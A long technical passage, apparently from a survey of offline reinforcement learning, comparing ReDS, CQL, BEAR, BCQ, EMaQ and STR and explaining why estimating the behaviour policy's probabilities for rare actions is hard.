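In the two-action room, ρ settles on the wrong direction. When π is still a copy of β, CQL's penalty is zero for both actions. ReDS instead raises the value of the way out by 0.5α and slightly lowers the value of the wrong direction, so the regulariser itself favours the better action.

ReDS only approximates a support constraint. Its penalty is zero for every action when π = 2β − ρ, so a policy that incurs no penalty can take an action at most twice as often as β does. In the room, π could take the way out 10% of the time, compared with 5% for β, whereas a true support constraint would let π take it every time without penalty. The equal split between π and ρ is arbitrary, as Singh and colleagues say. Giving ρ 90% of the weight would raise the limit to ten times β's probability but weaken the penalty on π's own unfamiliar actions.

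Part of the effect of ReDS also comes from a smaller α. When τ is very large, ρ becomes a copy of β, and the method reduces to CQL with α halved. A smaller α can't explain the maze result, however, because CQL failed there at every α tested, while ReDS reached the goal in 80% of runs.

### Tests on uneven data

For a harder test, Singh and colleagues collected new data in D4RL's medium and large AntMaze mazes. In the "noisy" datasets, they added random noise to the robot's actions, with a variance that depends on its position in the maze. In the "biased" datasets, they also added a strong push whose direction changes from region to region.

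C_diff is hard to compute when states are continuous, because it requires an estimate of μ. A substitute is the standard deviation of D(π, β) across the states in each dataset, where π is a policy trained with CQL. It was 18 for the noisy data and 9 for the biased data, compared with 2 for D4RL's own AntMaze data.

Singh and colleagues compared ReDS with CQL, IQL, BEAR and EDAC. IQL estimates values using only recorded actions. BEAR is the support-constrained algorithm from the 2019 paper by Kumar and colleagues. EDAC, which Singh and colleagues also count as a support constraint, trains many Q-networks and lowers the value of actions for which their estimates differ.

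| Dataset | ReDS | CQL | IQL | BEAR | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, noisy | 73 | 55 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium maze, biased | 74 | 73 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Large maze, noisy | 53 | 42 | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Large maze, biased | 45 | 50 | 41 | 0 | 0 |

ReDS beat CQL by 18 and 11 points on the noisy data, where the divergence varies most. On the biased data it was one point ahead in the medium maze and five behind in the large one. Each score is an average over only three training runs, so gaps of one or five points mean little. All the scores are also inflated, because each method was scored at an "oracle" checkpoint, the one that did best in the simulator. In addition, τ for ReDS was chosen from four values, while CQL and IQL kept their settings from the original AntMaze tasks.

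The zeros for BEAR and EDAC complicate the case for support constraints. If a looser constraint within β's support were enough, these two should also have done well. The experiment is stronger evidence for this particular modification of CQL than for support constraints in general.

The robot-arm tasks give a cleaner comparison of CQL and ReDS, because the two methods differ there in only one respect and the unevenness of the data varies from task to task. The policies recorded in the data grasp objects fairly reliably but tend to put them in the wrong place.

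| Task | Standard deviation of D across states | CQL success | ReDS success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin sorting, easy | 7.9 | 31.2% | 31.4% |
| Picking and placing | 48.7 | 6.5% | 15.1% |
| Bin sorting, hard | 59.6 | 6.1% | 23.1% |

ReDS made no difference on the most even data and nearly quadrupled the success rate on the least even data. The paper's explanation predicts this pattern, though the evidence comes from only three tasks. ReDS also had the higher aggregate score on ten Atari games, both with data mixed from two policies and with data mixed from five.

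On six of D4RL's locomotion datasets, ReDS scored 550 in total and CQL 524. The ReDS paper describes this as similar performance and argues that D4RL's data are not heteroskedastic, since SAC keeps a policy's randomness roughly even across states. If so, good D4RL scores for distribution-matching methods are weak evidence of how those methods would handle driving data.

### Learning a strength for each state

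Several methods published since 2025 learn the strength state by state, but they differ in what they base it on. *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trains a network that outputs a separate coefficient for every state. It applies this to CQL and to TD3+BC, an actor-critic method that penalises the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. The coefficient falls in states where the recorded actions are within a threshold distance of the policy's, and rises where they are further away. The threshold increases during training.

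In a state where β's actions are widely scattered, no single action is close to all of them, so this rule can tighten the constraint in TD3+BC where the maze task requires a looser one. Luo and colleagues report that the coefficients alone did poorly on low-quality data, because they pull the policy towards bad actions as well as good ones. The researchers therefore apply the constraint only to actions that either come from high-return runs or have a positive estimated advantage.

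With both changes, the average score on twelve D4RL locomotion datasets rose from 83 to 93 for TD3+BC and from 86 to 95 for CQL. On six AntMaze datasets, it rose from 22 to 46 for TD3+BC and from 49 to 68 for CQL. These scores are averages over four training runs. A fixed coefficient did worse in an ablation, but D4RL's data are fairly even by Singh and colleagues' measure, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from handling unevenness.

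*Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL Under Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) uses a rule closer to a support constraint. Its coefficient depends on the state and action, and approaches zero when the policy's action lies within the data. Mao and colleagues (2025) instead vary the constraint around each recorded action, allowing more room around poor actions than good ones. Other recent work adapts the constraint to the dataset. *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims to remove the need to tune the constraint's scale for each dataset. Wang and Villalobos-Arias adjust the divergence for data from policies of mixed skill in *General Flexible f-divergence for Challenging Offline RL Datasets with Low Stochasticity* (2026).

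The most direct use of β's variability is in training robots while a human operator corrects them. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) recorded 20 demonstrations of hanging a decorative knot. The operators acted consistently when picking up the knot and inconsistently in the steps that needed precision. Their algorithm, SiLRI, requires the policy's action to lie within κσ(s) of the operators' average action, where σ(s) is the standard deviation of the operators' actions in that state and κ is a constant. A separate multiplier for each state rises when the policy exceeds this limit and falls when the policy is within it. SiLRI reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time needed by HIL-SERL, an established method for learning with human corrections.

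In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that even one strength per state is too coarse. When their robot plugged in a phone charger, the spread of the human corrections differed about threefold between the arm's joints. BEE therefore divides the squared deviation in each dimension of the action by the variance of the corrections in that dimension, which keeps the policy close to the human only in the dimensions where the human is consistent. A single limit per state worked just as well on the charging task, where the robot was already good, but much worse on hanging up a snack packet, where the starting policy never succeeded. BEE reached 85% success on that task, in three rounds of 20 trials.

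These robots keep acting while they learn, so they can correct the overestimates that a loose constraint allows. For an offline learner, a wide spread of recorded actions justifies a looser constraint only if the dataset contains enough examples of each action to estimate its value, which can't be judged from the spread alone.

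## Why are the probabilities of rare actions hard to estimate?

KL limits, support constraints and density penalties all depend on β(a|s), which the learner usually has to estimate from the recordings. The estimates are good for actions that β takes often and poor for rare ones. But a policy often has to shift towards the rare ones to do much better than β.

### Counting occurrences

In the simplest case, the dataset contains many visits to the same state and there are only a few possible actions. The estimate of β(a|s) is the number of times β took the action divided by the number of visits. An action with probability 0.01 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 visits. If it never appears, its estimated probability is zero and its −log β is infinite, so no finite KL limit allows the learned policy to take it.

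If a rare action appears in the data, the relative error of its estimated probability is typically about 1/√k, where k is the expected number of occurrences. An action with a probability of 0.001 should occur about 10 times in 10,000 visits to a state, so the relative error is about 32%. For an action with a probability of 0.5, the relative error after the same number of visits is about 1%. Reducing the rare action's error to 10% would take 100,000 visits.

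A common fix is to add a small imaginary count to every action before dividing. This removes the zeros, but the estimate for an unseen action then depends on the size of the added count. With ten actions and 100 visits, adding 1 to each count gives an unseen action a probability of 0.009, and adding 0.01 gives it 0.0001. These estimates differ by 4.5 nats in −log β, and there is almost nothing in the data to help choose between them.

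### How the constraint magnifies the error

A KL limit uses log β, and some support-constrained algorithms use the ratio π/β. Both are sensitive to relative error, so the same absolute error matters much more for low-probability actions. In each row of this table, the estimate of β is too low by 0.009, and π takes the action half the time.

| True β | Estimated β | Error in −log β (nats) | True π/β | Estimated π/β |
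|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.491 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.09 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 2.30 | 50 | 500 |

Training does little to remove such errors. Researchers normally fit a behaviour model by maximum likelihood, as in behaviour cloning. That objective averages over β's actions, whereas KL(π‖β) averages over π's. Suppose the model gives an action a probability of 0.0001 when the true probability is 0.001. This worsens the training objective by only 0.0014 nats per recorded action, because β rarely takes the action. But if π takes it half the time, the estimate of KL(π‖β) is 1.15 nats too high, an error more than twice the half-nat budget in the earlier examples.

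An underestimate like this one makes the constraint too tight. Overestimates are riskier because they make the penalty too small, so training moves the actor toward the overestimated actions, just as it does toward actions with inflated Q-values. Overestimated probabilities and inflated Q-values often occur together, since both errors are largest where data are scarce.

### One recorded action per state

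When states are continuous, as in HalfCheetah, the robot almost never visits exactly the same state twice. Each state in the dataset therefore has only one recorded action, so probabilities can't be estimated by counting how often each action was taken in a state. The behaviour model has to combine data from similar states, and the density it gives to untried actions depends on the shape of the distribution its designers assumed.

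Errors also add up over the dimensions of the action. Suppose β is Gaussian in each of the six torques, and a model has the correct means but standard deviations that are all 20% too small. At the centre, the model's −log β is 1.3 nats too low. At an action two standard deviations from the mean in every torque, it is 5.4 nats too high, so the model underestimates the density there by a factor of more than 200.

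A flexible network can also fit the single recorded action too closely, raising its likelihood without limit by placing the mean exactly on that action and shrinking the variance towards zero. Implementations often set a minimum variance to prevent this, but that minimum is another choice that the data do not determine.

### What different behaviour models get wrong

The simplest behaviour model for continuous actions is a single Gaussian, or bell curve, whose mean and variance a network computes from the state. It fails when β's actions form separate clusters, as in the earlier example of demonstrations that pass an obstacle on the left or the right. If the two clusters are centred at −1 and 1, each with half the actions and a standard deviation of 0.1, the best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. It gives a density of 0.40 at 0, where the true density is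 below 10⁻²¹, and only 0.24 at the cluster centres, where the true density is 2.0. A density penalty based on this model would therefore push the policy towards 0 and into the obstacle.

In *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chae, Park and colleagues (2026) ran a two-dimensional version of this test with four clusters. They fitted several kinds of model to the same samples, then compared the actions each model generated and the density it assigned. As expected, the Gaussian's density peaked in the empty space between the clusters.

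Their second model was a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE draws a random code z and passes it, together with the state, through a network that outputs an action. The density of an action is an average over all the codes that could have produced it, which is too expensive to compute exactly. A second network q therefore guesses which codes are likely for a given action, and this yields a lower bound on the log density, called the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

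log p(a|s) = ELBO(s, a) + KL(q's guess ‖ the true distribution of codes for a)

The ELBO is too low by the last term, which varies from action to action, so the ELBO can rank two actions in the wrong order. In the test by Chae and colleagues, the VAE found all four clusters but also generated a noticeable number of actions outside them, and its ELBO looked quite different from the true density.

Diffusion models learn to turn random noise into an action by removing the noise in small steps. With 50 steps, the diffusion model mostly generated actions inside the clusters, and with 10 steps it did worse. Even when its samples were good, its density estimate, which is also an ELBO, barely distinguished the clusters from the space between them.

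Lower bounds also make ratios hard to estimate, because the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound. *PolicyFlow* (2026), a paper on online learning, describes this weakness in a method that uses ELBOs to estimate the ratio between a policy's new and old probabilities. The estimates are more reliable when the ratio rises than when it falls, and this imbalance can add noise and destabilise training.

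A normalising flow avoids the bound. It moves a random point z from a simple bell curve to an action a through an invertible transformation, and keeps track of how much the transformation stretches the space around the point:

log p(a|s) = log p₀(z) − (log of the total stretching between z and a)

Here p₀ is the density of the bell curve. Stretching spreads the same probability over a larger region, so the density falls. In the four-cluster test, only the flow produced both good samples and a density close to the true one, although the evidence is a set of plots from one synthetic problem with two-dimensional actions.

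This accuracy takes extra computation. The flow that Chae and colleagues used moves the point gradually, so each density requires several passes through the network and derivatives of its output. Their offline algorithm reached high returns only with ten or more steps, which suggests that a crude approximation of the density isn't enough. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026) notes that older flows could represent only a limited range of distributions. It uses a newer, autoregressive flow for robot arms, then distils the trained policy into one that takes less computation to run.

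### Do better density estimates raise returns?

*Constrained Policy Optimization with Explicit Behavior Density for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced CPED, which estimates β with a flow-GAN. This is a flow trained with both maximum likelihood and an adversarial objective, in which a second network is trained to distinguish generated actions from recorded ones. CPED combines the two because maximum likelihood alone tends to spread probability over every cluster, however small, and works poorly when the model cannot represent the true distribution.

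Zhang and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, the KL divergence from the true distribution to the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n data points. But the divergence averages over β's actions, so it can be small even when the estimate for a rare action is badly wrong. With a million data points, 1/√n is 0.001. A tenfold error on an action with a probability of 0.001 adds only 0.0014 to the divergence, so the theorem would barely rule it out even with a favourable constant.

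They also compared a flow-GAN with a VAE on 12.8 million points from simple two-dimensional distributions. For a mixture of two bell curves, the average log-likelihood of the generated samples was −6 for the flow-GAN and −50 for the VAE, against about −3 for real samples. This comparison tests whether the models generate plausible points, which the diffusion results show is different from assigning the right densities. Poor training may explain part of the gap, because the VAE did even worse on a single bell curve (−141), which a plain Gaussian could fit almost perfectly.

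On D4RL, CPED scored a total of 792 on nine locomotion datasets and 377 on six AntMaze datasets. SPOT, an earlier method that penalises low density under a VAE, scored 773 and 360. These differences are smaller than the reported standard deviations of the totals. SPOT also keeps its constraint fixed, while CPED loosens its constraint during training, which considerably improved its results on most locomotion tasks. Zhang and colleagues tried the same schedule with SPOT on three tasks and it did not help, but the comparison still cannot isolate the effect of the density model.

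Chae and colleagues build on FQL, which keeps the policy near samples from a flow model of β but doesn't use the flow's densities. Their algorithm uses those densities to lower the Q-values of unlikely actions.

| Benchmark | FQL (flow samples only) | With flow densities added |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion, 9 datasets | 71.8 | 88.2 |
| D4RL AntMaze, 6 datasets | 83.5 | 90.5 |
| OGBench, 50 tasks | 43.6 | 60.3 |

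OGBench is a newer and harder collection of navigation and manipulation tasks. The gains show that flow densities are good enough to be useful, but accurate densities aren't always necessary. ReBRAC, an older method without a density model, averaged 88.5 on the same locomotion datasets. It fell behind on OGBench, scoring 31.0, though its policy is also less flexible.

The evidence on diffusion models conflicts. In *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Guo and colleagues (2025) use a diffusion model's training loss on an action as a stand-in for −log β. Replacing SPOT's VAE with this estimate raised returns in most of the locomotion tasks they tested. Yet in the four-cluster test, the diffusion model's ELBO was nearly useless as a density estimate. The results may differ because a penalty can work without accurate densities if it rises reliably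 as the policy moves away from the data, or because the locomotion data rarely contain separate clusters. Neither paper tests these explanations.

Gao and colleagues also found that the required accuracy depends on the shape of the constraint. Their own penalty is close to a step function, nearly constant on either side of the edge of the estimated support, so a small error in density near that edge can switch nearly the whole penalty on or off. With a VAE, this penalty did poorly on many tasks. SPOT's penalty changes gradually with log β, so the same error has a smaller effect.

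### Why flows still need a threshold

A flow applies an invertible transformation to a bell curve, so it gives some density, however small, to every action it can reach. The support is therefore useful only with a density threshold ε, as with a plain bell curve. Chae and colleagues apply their full penalty at zero density and reduce it steadily to zero at ε. They include the threshold because even a good flow places some spurious density outside the data.

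For AntMaze, the threshold ε is the lowest density that the flow gives to any recorded action in the dataset. This protects every recorded action, but a single action that the flow fits badly can lower the threshold for all states. For the locomotion tasks, the threshold in each state is the density of the action recorded there. If that action is common, the algorithm penalises rarer actions in the same state, even good ones. The choice of threshold clearly affected returns on one locomotion dataset and one AntMaze dataset, but hardly affected them on another AntMaze dataset.

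CPED sets the threshold ε to the mean likelihood of a batch of recorded actions. Data are plentiful there, so errors in the far tail affect the constraint less. The threshold is also strict, since if β were a Gaussian over six torques, a threshold at the average log density would exclude about 42% of β's own actions. CPED's threshold still gave higher and steadier returns than ε = 0 in most locomotion tasks. At least on D4RL, the benefit of avoiding the tail can evidently outweigh the loss of the rare good actions in it.

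### Two ablations that disagree

Two studies of support-constrained methods compared a Gaussian with a VAE as the behaviour model and got different results. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced SPOT in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. When they replaced its VAE with a Gaussian, returns fell, most of all on the medium-expert and AntMaze datasets. Mao and colleagues (2023) made the opposite change to their algorithm, STR, which uses a Gaussian by default. With a VAE, STR performed almost the same, except on Hopper's random data, where it did worse.

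The most likely explanation is that the two algorithms use β at different actions. SPOT evaluates the density at the action the policy proposes, which may lie anywhere. STR needs the ratio π/β only at recorded actions and then rescales the ratios across each batch.

In the example with clusters at −1 and 1, the Gaussian's density is highest in the gap between them, so SPOT's penalty leads the policy into the gap. STR never uses the density there. The Gaussian underestimates the density at both clusters by the same factor of about 8, and STR's rescaling cancels this factor because all the ratios share it. STR's policy is also a Gaussian and starts as a copy of the behaviour model, so the ratio is initially exactly 1 for every recorded action, however badly the model fits.

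The choice of tasks may explain part of the disagreement, because Mao and colleagues' ablation covers only locomotion. But on AntMaze, STR scored 430 with its Gaussian and SPOT scored 360 with its VAE, so a Gaussian can evidently produce good results there.

Wu and colleagues also found that averaging over more random codes, which tightens the VAE's bound, brought no improvement over using a single code. This suggests that density accuracy matters only up to a point. A tighter bound on the VAE's own density does not help if that density matches β poorly. Wu and colleagues name the accuracy of the behaviour model as a limitation of SPOT and of most similar methods.

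### Variance collapse away from the data

The errors described so far concern unfamiliar actions in recorded states, but a behaviour model can make worse errors in unfamiliar states. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied online reinforcement learning with a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to a model of an expert's demonstrations. A Gaussian model should have a large variance away from those demonstrations, because the expert's action there is very uncertain. They found that the variance instead collapsed towards zero, and shrank further as training went on. Maximum likelihood training fits the network only to recorded states, so nothing prevents this collapse elsewhere.

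When both policies are Gaussian, with means μ and μ₀ and standard deviations σ and σ₀, the divergence for a single action dimension is

KL(π‖β) = log(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²)/(2σ₀²) − 1/2

The behaviour model's variance σ₀² is in the denominator of the KL divergence. If the policy's mean and the model's mean differ by 0.1, the term containing their difference is 0.5 nats when σ₀² is 0.01 and 5 nats when it is 0.001. The gradient of log β with respect to the action, which pulls the policy back towards the model's mean, also grows as 1/σ₀². The pull is therefore strongest in states where the model has the least information about what the expert would do.

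To separate this effect from that of a bad mean, Rudner and colleagues fixed the mean at one that achieves 60% of the best performance and tried variances of 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001. As the variance fell, the KL penalty and the gradients exploded, training became unstable, and returns stagnated or collapsed. At even smaller variances, the gradients grew too large for the computer to represent.

Neither rewarding the behaviour model for spreading out its actions nor averaging several networks prevented the collapse. A minimum variance of about 0.01 keeps the numbers finite, but the penalty still pulls the policy towards a mean that is nearly arbitrary in unfamiliar states. A Gaussian process worked better. It bases its predictions directly on the similarity between a new state and the recorded ones, and its variance grows as that similarity falls.

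Rudner and colleagues compared the repairs on a task in which a simulated hand opens a door. The behaviour models differed only in their variances. They all had the same mean, which succeeded about 80% of the time when used by itself. With variances from neural networks, the trained policy never exceeded about 20% success and eventually got worse. With variances from the Gaussian process, it reached nearly 100%.

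A Gaussian process needs much more computation as the dataset grows. On HalfCheetah, with 15,000 recorded steps, a round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12. The computation needed for a density grows with the square of the number of recorded steps, and most D4RL locomotion datasets have a million or more.

Offline training is less affected by this form of collapse because it usually evaluates the constraint only in recorded states. The problem returns when a program keeps learning online with a penalty based on the old behaviour model.

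### Rare outputs of language models

Language models avoid only part of the estimation problem. A model can compute the exact probability of any given next token (a word or part of a word), and a KL penalty in language-model training needs only these probabilities, for text that the model has already produced. But the probabilities don't measure how often a model will produce a rare output across all the inputs it may receive, and they may be too high for acts that no person in the training data would have committed.

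*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) describes the first of these problems. Each model in the paper always outputs its top-rated token, so all the randomness comes from the input, and the task is to estimate how often a particular token is rated highest. Sampling fails for the same reason as counting rare actions. If the token's probability is far below 1/n, n random inputs will almost always contain no example, and the estimate will be zero whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

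Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested several alternatives on probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, using small models with one, two and four layers. The reference values came from 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion. Even that many inputs should produce only about four examples of a one-in-a-billion event, which gives its estimated probability a relative error of nearly 50%.

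Some methods search for inputs that trigger the token, then correct their estimates for the search. For the rarest tokens, these methods often found no such input and estimated the probability as zero. Another method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits the model's internal activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. This creates many more cases to count, but it assumes that the two parts are independent, which they are not. QLD overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

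Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It finds a milder condition that a fair share of activations meet, then a stricter one that a fair share of those meet, and so on until it reaches the rare event, and then multiplies the shares. Its estimates were less biased than QLD's but more scattered from token to token. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat QLD for the one-layer and four-layer models and did about as well or better for the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD did better because its estimates were biased upward.

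For a constraint on a learned policy, the costs run the other way, because overestimates of β are the riskier error.

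## What does a support constraint allow, and how is it enforced?

A support constraint uses the estimate of β to forbid some actions in each state, and leaves the learned policy free to choose among the rest. Kumar and colleagues (2019) write the set of allowed policies as

Π_ε = all policies π for which π(a|s) = 0 whenever β(a|s) < ε

In the earlier ten-action state, where β takes each action 10% of the time, any ε up to 0.1 permits every action. The best policy in Π_ε therefore always takes the best action, while the best policy under a KL limit of half a nat takes it about half the time. If ε is above 0.1, no action is permitted and Π_ε is empty. In general, a threshold of ε permits at most 1/ε actions in a state.

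With a threshold of zero, a support constraint is always looser than a KL limit, because any policy with a finite KL(π‖β) takes only actions that β takes. With a positive threshold, a policy can satisfy the KL limit and still violate the support constraint. For example, if β takes an action 1% of the time and ε is 0.05, then β itself lies outside Π_ε, although its divergence from itself is zero.

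### What the error bound contains

Kumar and colleagues prove a bound that applies to any set of policies Π. They imagine running Q-learning for many rounds, always choosing the next action with a policy from Π. The resulting policy falls short of the best possible one by at most

γ/(1 − γ)² · C(Π) · (average over recorded states of the largest error δ that a policy in Π can meet) + α(Π)/(1 − γ)

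(The proof in their appendix has an extra factor of 2 in the first part, which the stated theorem omits.)

The second part is the suboptimality bias. α(Π) is the most a policy can lose by choosing one action under the constraint and acting perfectly afterwards, and dividing by 1 − γ accounts for the same loss at every step. If the ten-action state ends the run, it contributes about 0.5 to α under a KL limit of half a nat and zero under a support constraint with ε at 0.1 or below. α is a maximum over all states, so excluding the only good action in a single state is enough to make it large.

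The first part covers errors in the learned values. As before, δ(s, a) is the new error each round adds. The bound uses the largest average error that any allowed policy could have in a state. For a support constraint, this is the error of the worst-estimated permitted action.

The concentrability C(Π) measures how far allowed policies can drift from the recorded states. Let c(k) be the largest factor by which following policies from Π for k steps can make any state more common than it is in the dataset. C(Π) is a weighted average of c(k) over all k, and at γ = 0.99 the weights are highest at about 100 steps. C(Π) is infinite if the allowed policies can reach a state that is not in the dataset.

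Widening Π can only lower α and raise the first part. For a support constraint, ε controls both. If β takes the best action 5% of the time, α is zero for any ε up to 0.05 and then jumps to its full value, because the constraint either permits an action or excludes it. The effect of ε on concentrability comes from a second theorem:

C(Π_ε) ≤ C(β) · (1 + γ(1 − ε)/((1 − γ) · f(ε)))

Here f(ε) is the share of the dataset recorded in the rarest state that a policy can reach using permitted actions. Raising ε rules out some of the actions that lead to rare states, so f(ε) rises and the bound on C falls. The factor 1 − ε hardly matters at the small thresholds useful in practice.

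The bounds in both theorems are too loose to help in choosing ε. If the rarest reachable state makes up one ten-thousandth of the data and ε is 0.05, the second theorem allows C to be about 940,000 times C(β) at γ = 0.99. But the true ratio of visits is at most 10,000, which a policy would reach only by spending all of its time in that state. The first theorem then multiplies C by another 9,900.

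Kumar and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a small grid in which β usually leads to the wrong corner. Without a constraint, large errors spread from rarely visited cells into common ones. Evaluating only β keeps the errors small but gives a poor policy, and an intermediate constraint does better than either. The bound also covers KL limits, so it is a reason to prefer support constraints only if δ is about equally small for common and rare permitted actions, which Kumar and colleagues assume.

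### BEAR and the distance between samples

BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction) is the algorithm that Kumar and colleagues built on this analysis. Its actor maximises the estimated value while keeping its actions close to samples from β, which come from a Gaussian model of the recorded actions. It measures closeness by *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). For actions x drawn from π and y drawn from β,

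MMD² = average of k(x, x′) − 2 · average of k(x, y) + average of k(y, y′)

The kernel k measures how similar two actions are. Kumar and colleagues mostly use exp(−distance/σ), which is 1 for identical actions and falls as they move apart. BEAR requires the MMD, averaged over states, to stay below 0.05, and automatically adjusts the penalty strength to meet that limit. Computing the MMD needs no probabilities, so it avoids dividing by a badly estimated β.

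With unlimited samples, MMD is zero only when π and β are identical, so it is a distribution-matching distance. BEAR uses only four or five samples, which makes MMD act more like a support constraint. The first and last averages include the comparison of each sample with itself, which always gives 1. With n samples, this adds about (1 − typical similarity)/n for each distribution. The added amount is much larger for a widely spread policy than for a concentrated one, whose samples are already similar to each other.

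The size of the effect is easy to calculate when β is a bell curve over one torque and the kernel is much wider than the curve. The table compares a policy that always takes β's central action with an exact copy of β.

| Samples from each policy | Expected MMD² of "always central", relative to a copy of β |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 21 |

With four samples, a policy that concentrates on one common action gets a penalty only a little larger than one that copies β, but with a hundred samples the penalty is 21 times as large. Kumar and colleagues found the same effect in simulations. With up to about ten samples, the MMD between samples from a bell curve and samples from a flat distribution over its central range was slightly lower than the MMD between two sets of samples from the bell curve. In their experiments, four samples also gave somewhat better returns than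 ten.

The approximation can fail when β's actions form separate clusters. Suppose the clusters are at −1 and 1, and σ is 20, a width that worked in all of the paper's tasks. A policy that always chooses 0 then has almost the same MMD as one that always chooses 1, because such a wide kernel measures little more than the average distance between the policy's actions and β's, which is about 1 in both cases. Narrower kernels can distinguish the two policies. Kumar and colleagues tried a mixture of widths on two tasks, and it did as well as a single kernel or slightly better.

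They also replaced MMD with KL divergence in the same algorithm, using medium-quality data. The KL version did worse on Hopper and Walker2d, even after extensive tuning, and without that tuning its Q-values often diverged. On HalfCheetah it worked well and learned faster. BEAR's constraint differs too much from Π_ε for the theorems to explain MMD's advantage on Hopper and Walker2d.

### Choosing among samples from a model of β

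A learner can also stay within the support by considering only actions generated by a model of β. Fujimoto and colleagues introduced this approach in 2018 as batch-constrained Q-learning. The simplest version keeps a table with a separate value for each state and action, and takes the maximum in the Bellman target only over actions recorded in the next state. If the environment is deterministic and the recorded runs are complete, this method finds the best policy that uses only recorded transitions. That policy does at least as well as β from any recorded state.

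Continuous states rarely repeat, so the deep-learning version, BCQ, uses a VAE to generate n candidate actions for the current state. A second network shifts each candidate by at most Φ in every dimension to raise its estimated Q-value, and the policy takes the candidate with the highest Q-value. BCQ is behaviour cloning when n = 1 and Φ = 0, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning as n grows and Φ nears the full range of actions. The shift reduces the number of candidates needed, but it can push an action out of β's support.

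*EMaQ* (Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu, 2020) removed the second network. It draws N actions from the model and takes the one with the highest Q, both in the Bellman target and when the policy runs. A larger N weakens the constraint. At N = 1 the Q-function estimates the value of β, and as N grows it approaches the value of the best policy within β's support.

The policy can only choose an action that appears among the N draws, so N acts as a soft threshold on an action's probability. An action with probability b appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − b)^N.

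| β's probability of the action | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 63% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 10% | 33% |

If the effective threshold is the probability an action needs under β to appear among the draws half the time, it is 13% for five draws, 7% for ten and 0.7% for a hundred. With N draws, the policy can never take an action more than N times as often as β does. Its KL divergence from β is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.8 nats for five draws and 3.6 for a hundred. EMaQ with a small N therefore also limits KL divergence fairly tightly.

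If the values are exact, raising N never makes the policy worse. Ghasemipour and colleagues bound the remaining loss by γ/(1 − γ) times the largest gap in any state between the best supported action and the best of N draws. In the ten-action state this gap is 0.9^N, so it takes 22 draws to close 90% of the original gap of 1 and 44 to close 99%.

Ghasemipour and colleagues tried N from 5 to 400 with learned values, and the theory held on only some D4RL locomotion datasets. On medium-expert data, returns tended to fall as N rose. The researchers suggest that the learned values still contain errors, so a larger search finds more overestimated actions. Five draws were often enough to improve greatly on β. On HalfCheetah's random data, choosing the best of five random actions raised the return from about zero to 2,000. But in the smallest AntMaze mazes, the best settings of N were 50 and 100,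 and in the larger ones the agent never reached the goal at any N tested.

The choice of model for β matters more as N grows. Ghasemipour and colleagues compared a VAE with an autoregressive model, which generates the action one dimension at a time. When each model acted alone, their returns were almost identical. Inside EMaQ, the VAE did much worse than the autoregressive model, and its returns never rose steadily with N. Choosing the best of 100 draws depends on a model's rare actions, which have little effect on its returns when it acts alone.

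Sampling also becomes inefficient when an action has many dimensions. If a good action needs each of six torques to fall within the best tenth of β's choices, and the torques are independent, only one draw in a million will be good on average. Kumar and colleagues gave this inefficiency as a reason to train an actor in BEAR, and found that versions without an actor sometimes produced poor policies.

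### STR's small steps away from β

A trained actor can find rare actions without drawing millions of samples, but it needs something to keep it within the support. Supported trust region optimization (STR), the 2023 algorithm by Mao and colleagues, does this with the weighted-cloning formula from the KL-limited methods, which changes the proportions of actions but never adds or removes one. AWR and AWAC always start from β. STR starts from β once, and after that from its own current policy:

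πᵢ₊₁(a|s) = πᵢ(a|s) · exp(A(s, a)/λ) / Z(s)

A here is the advantage under πᵢ, which STR estimates again after each update. Every update is a small KL step, but there is no limit on the total distance from β. In the ten-action state with λ = 1, the probability of the best action changes as follows:

| Update | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the best action | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

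None of these steps exceeds 0.12 nats. Weighted cloning from β with the same λ would stay at a probability of 0.23 however long it trained. With λ = 1/6 it could reach 0.98 in one step, but would magnify any error in its single set of advantage estimates. STR can correct some of those errors between steps, as far as the data allow.

To train on πᵢ's actions, STR would need samples from πᵢ, but the dataset contains samples from β. It therefore weights each recorded action by how much more often πᵢ takes it than β does. The network maximises

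average over recorded (s, a) of πᵢ(a|s)/β(a|s) · exp(A(s, a)/λ) · log π(a|s)

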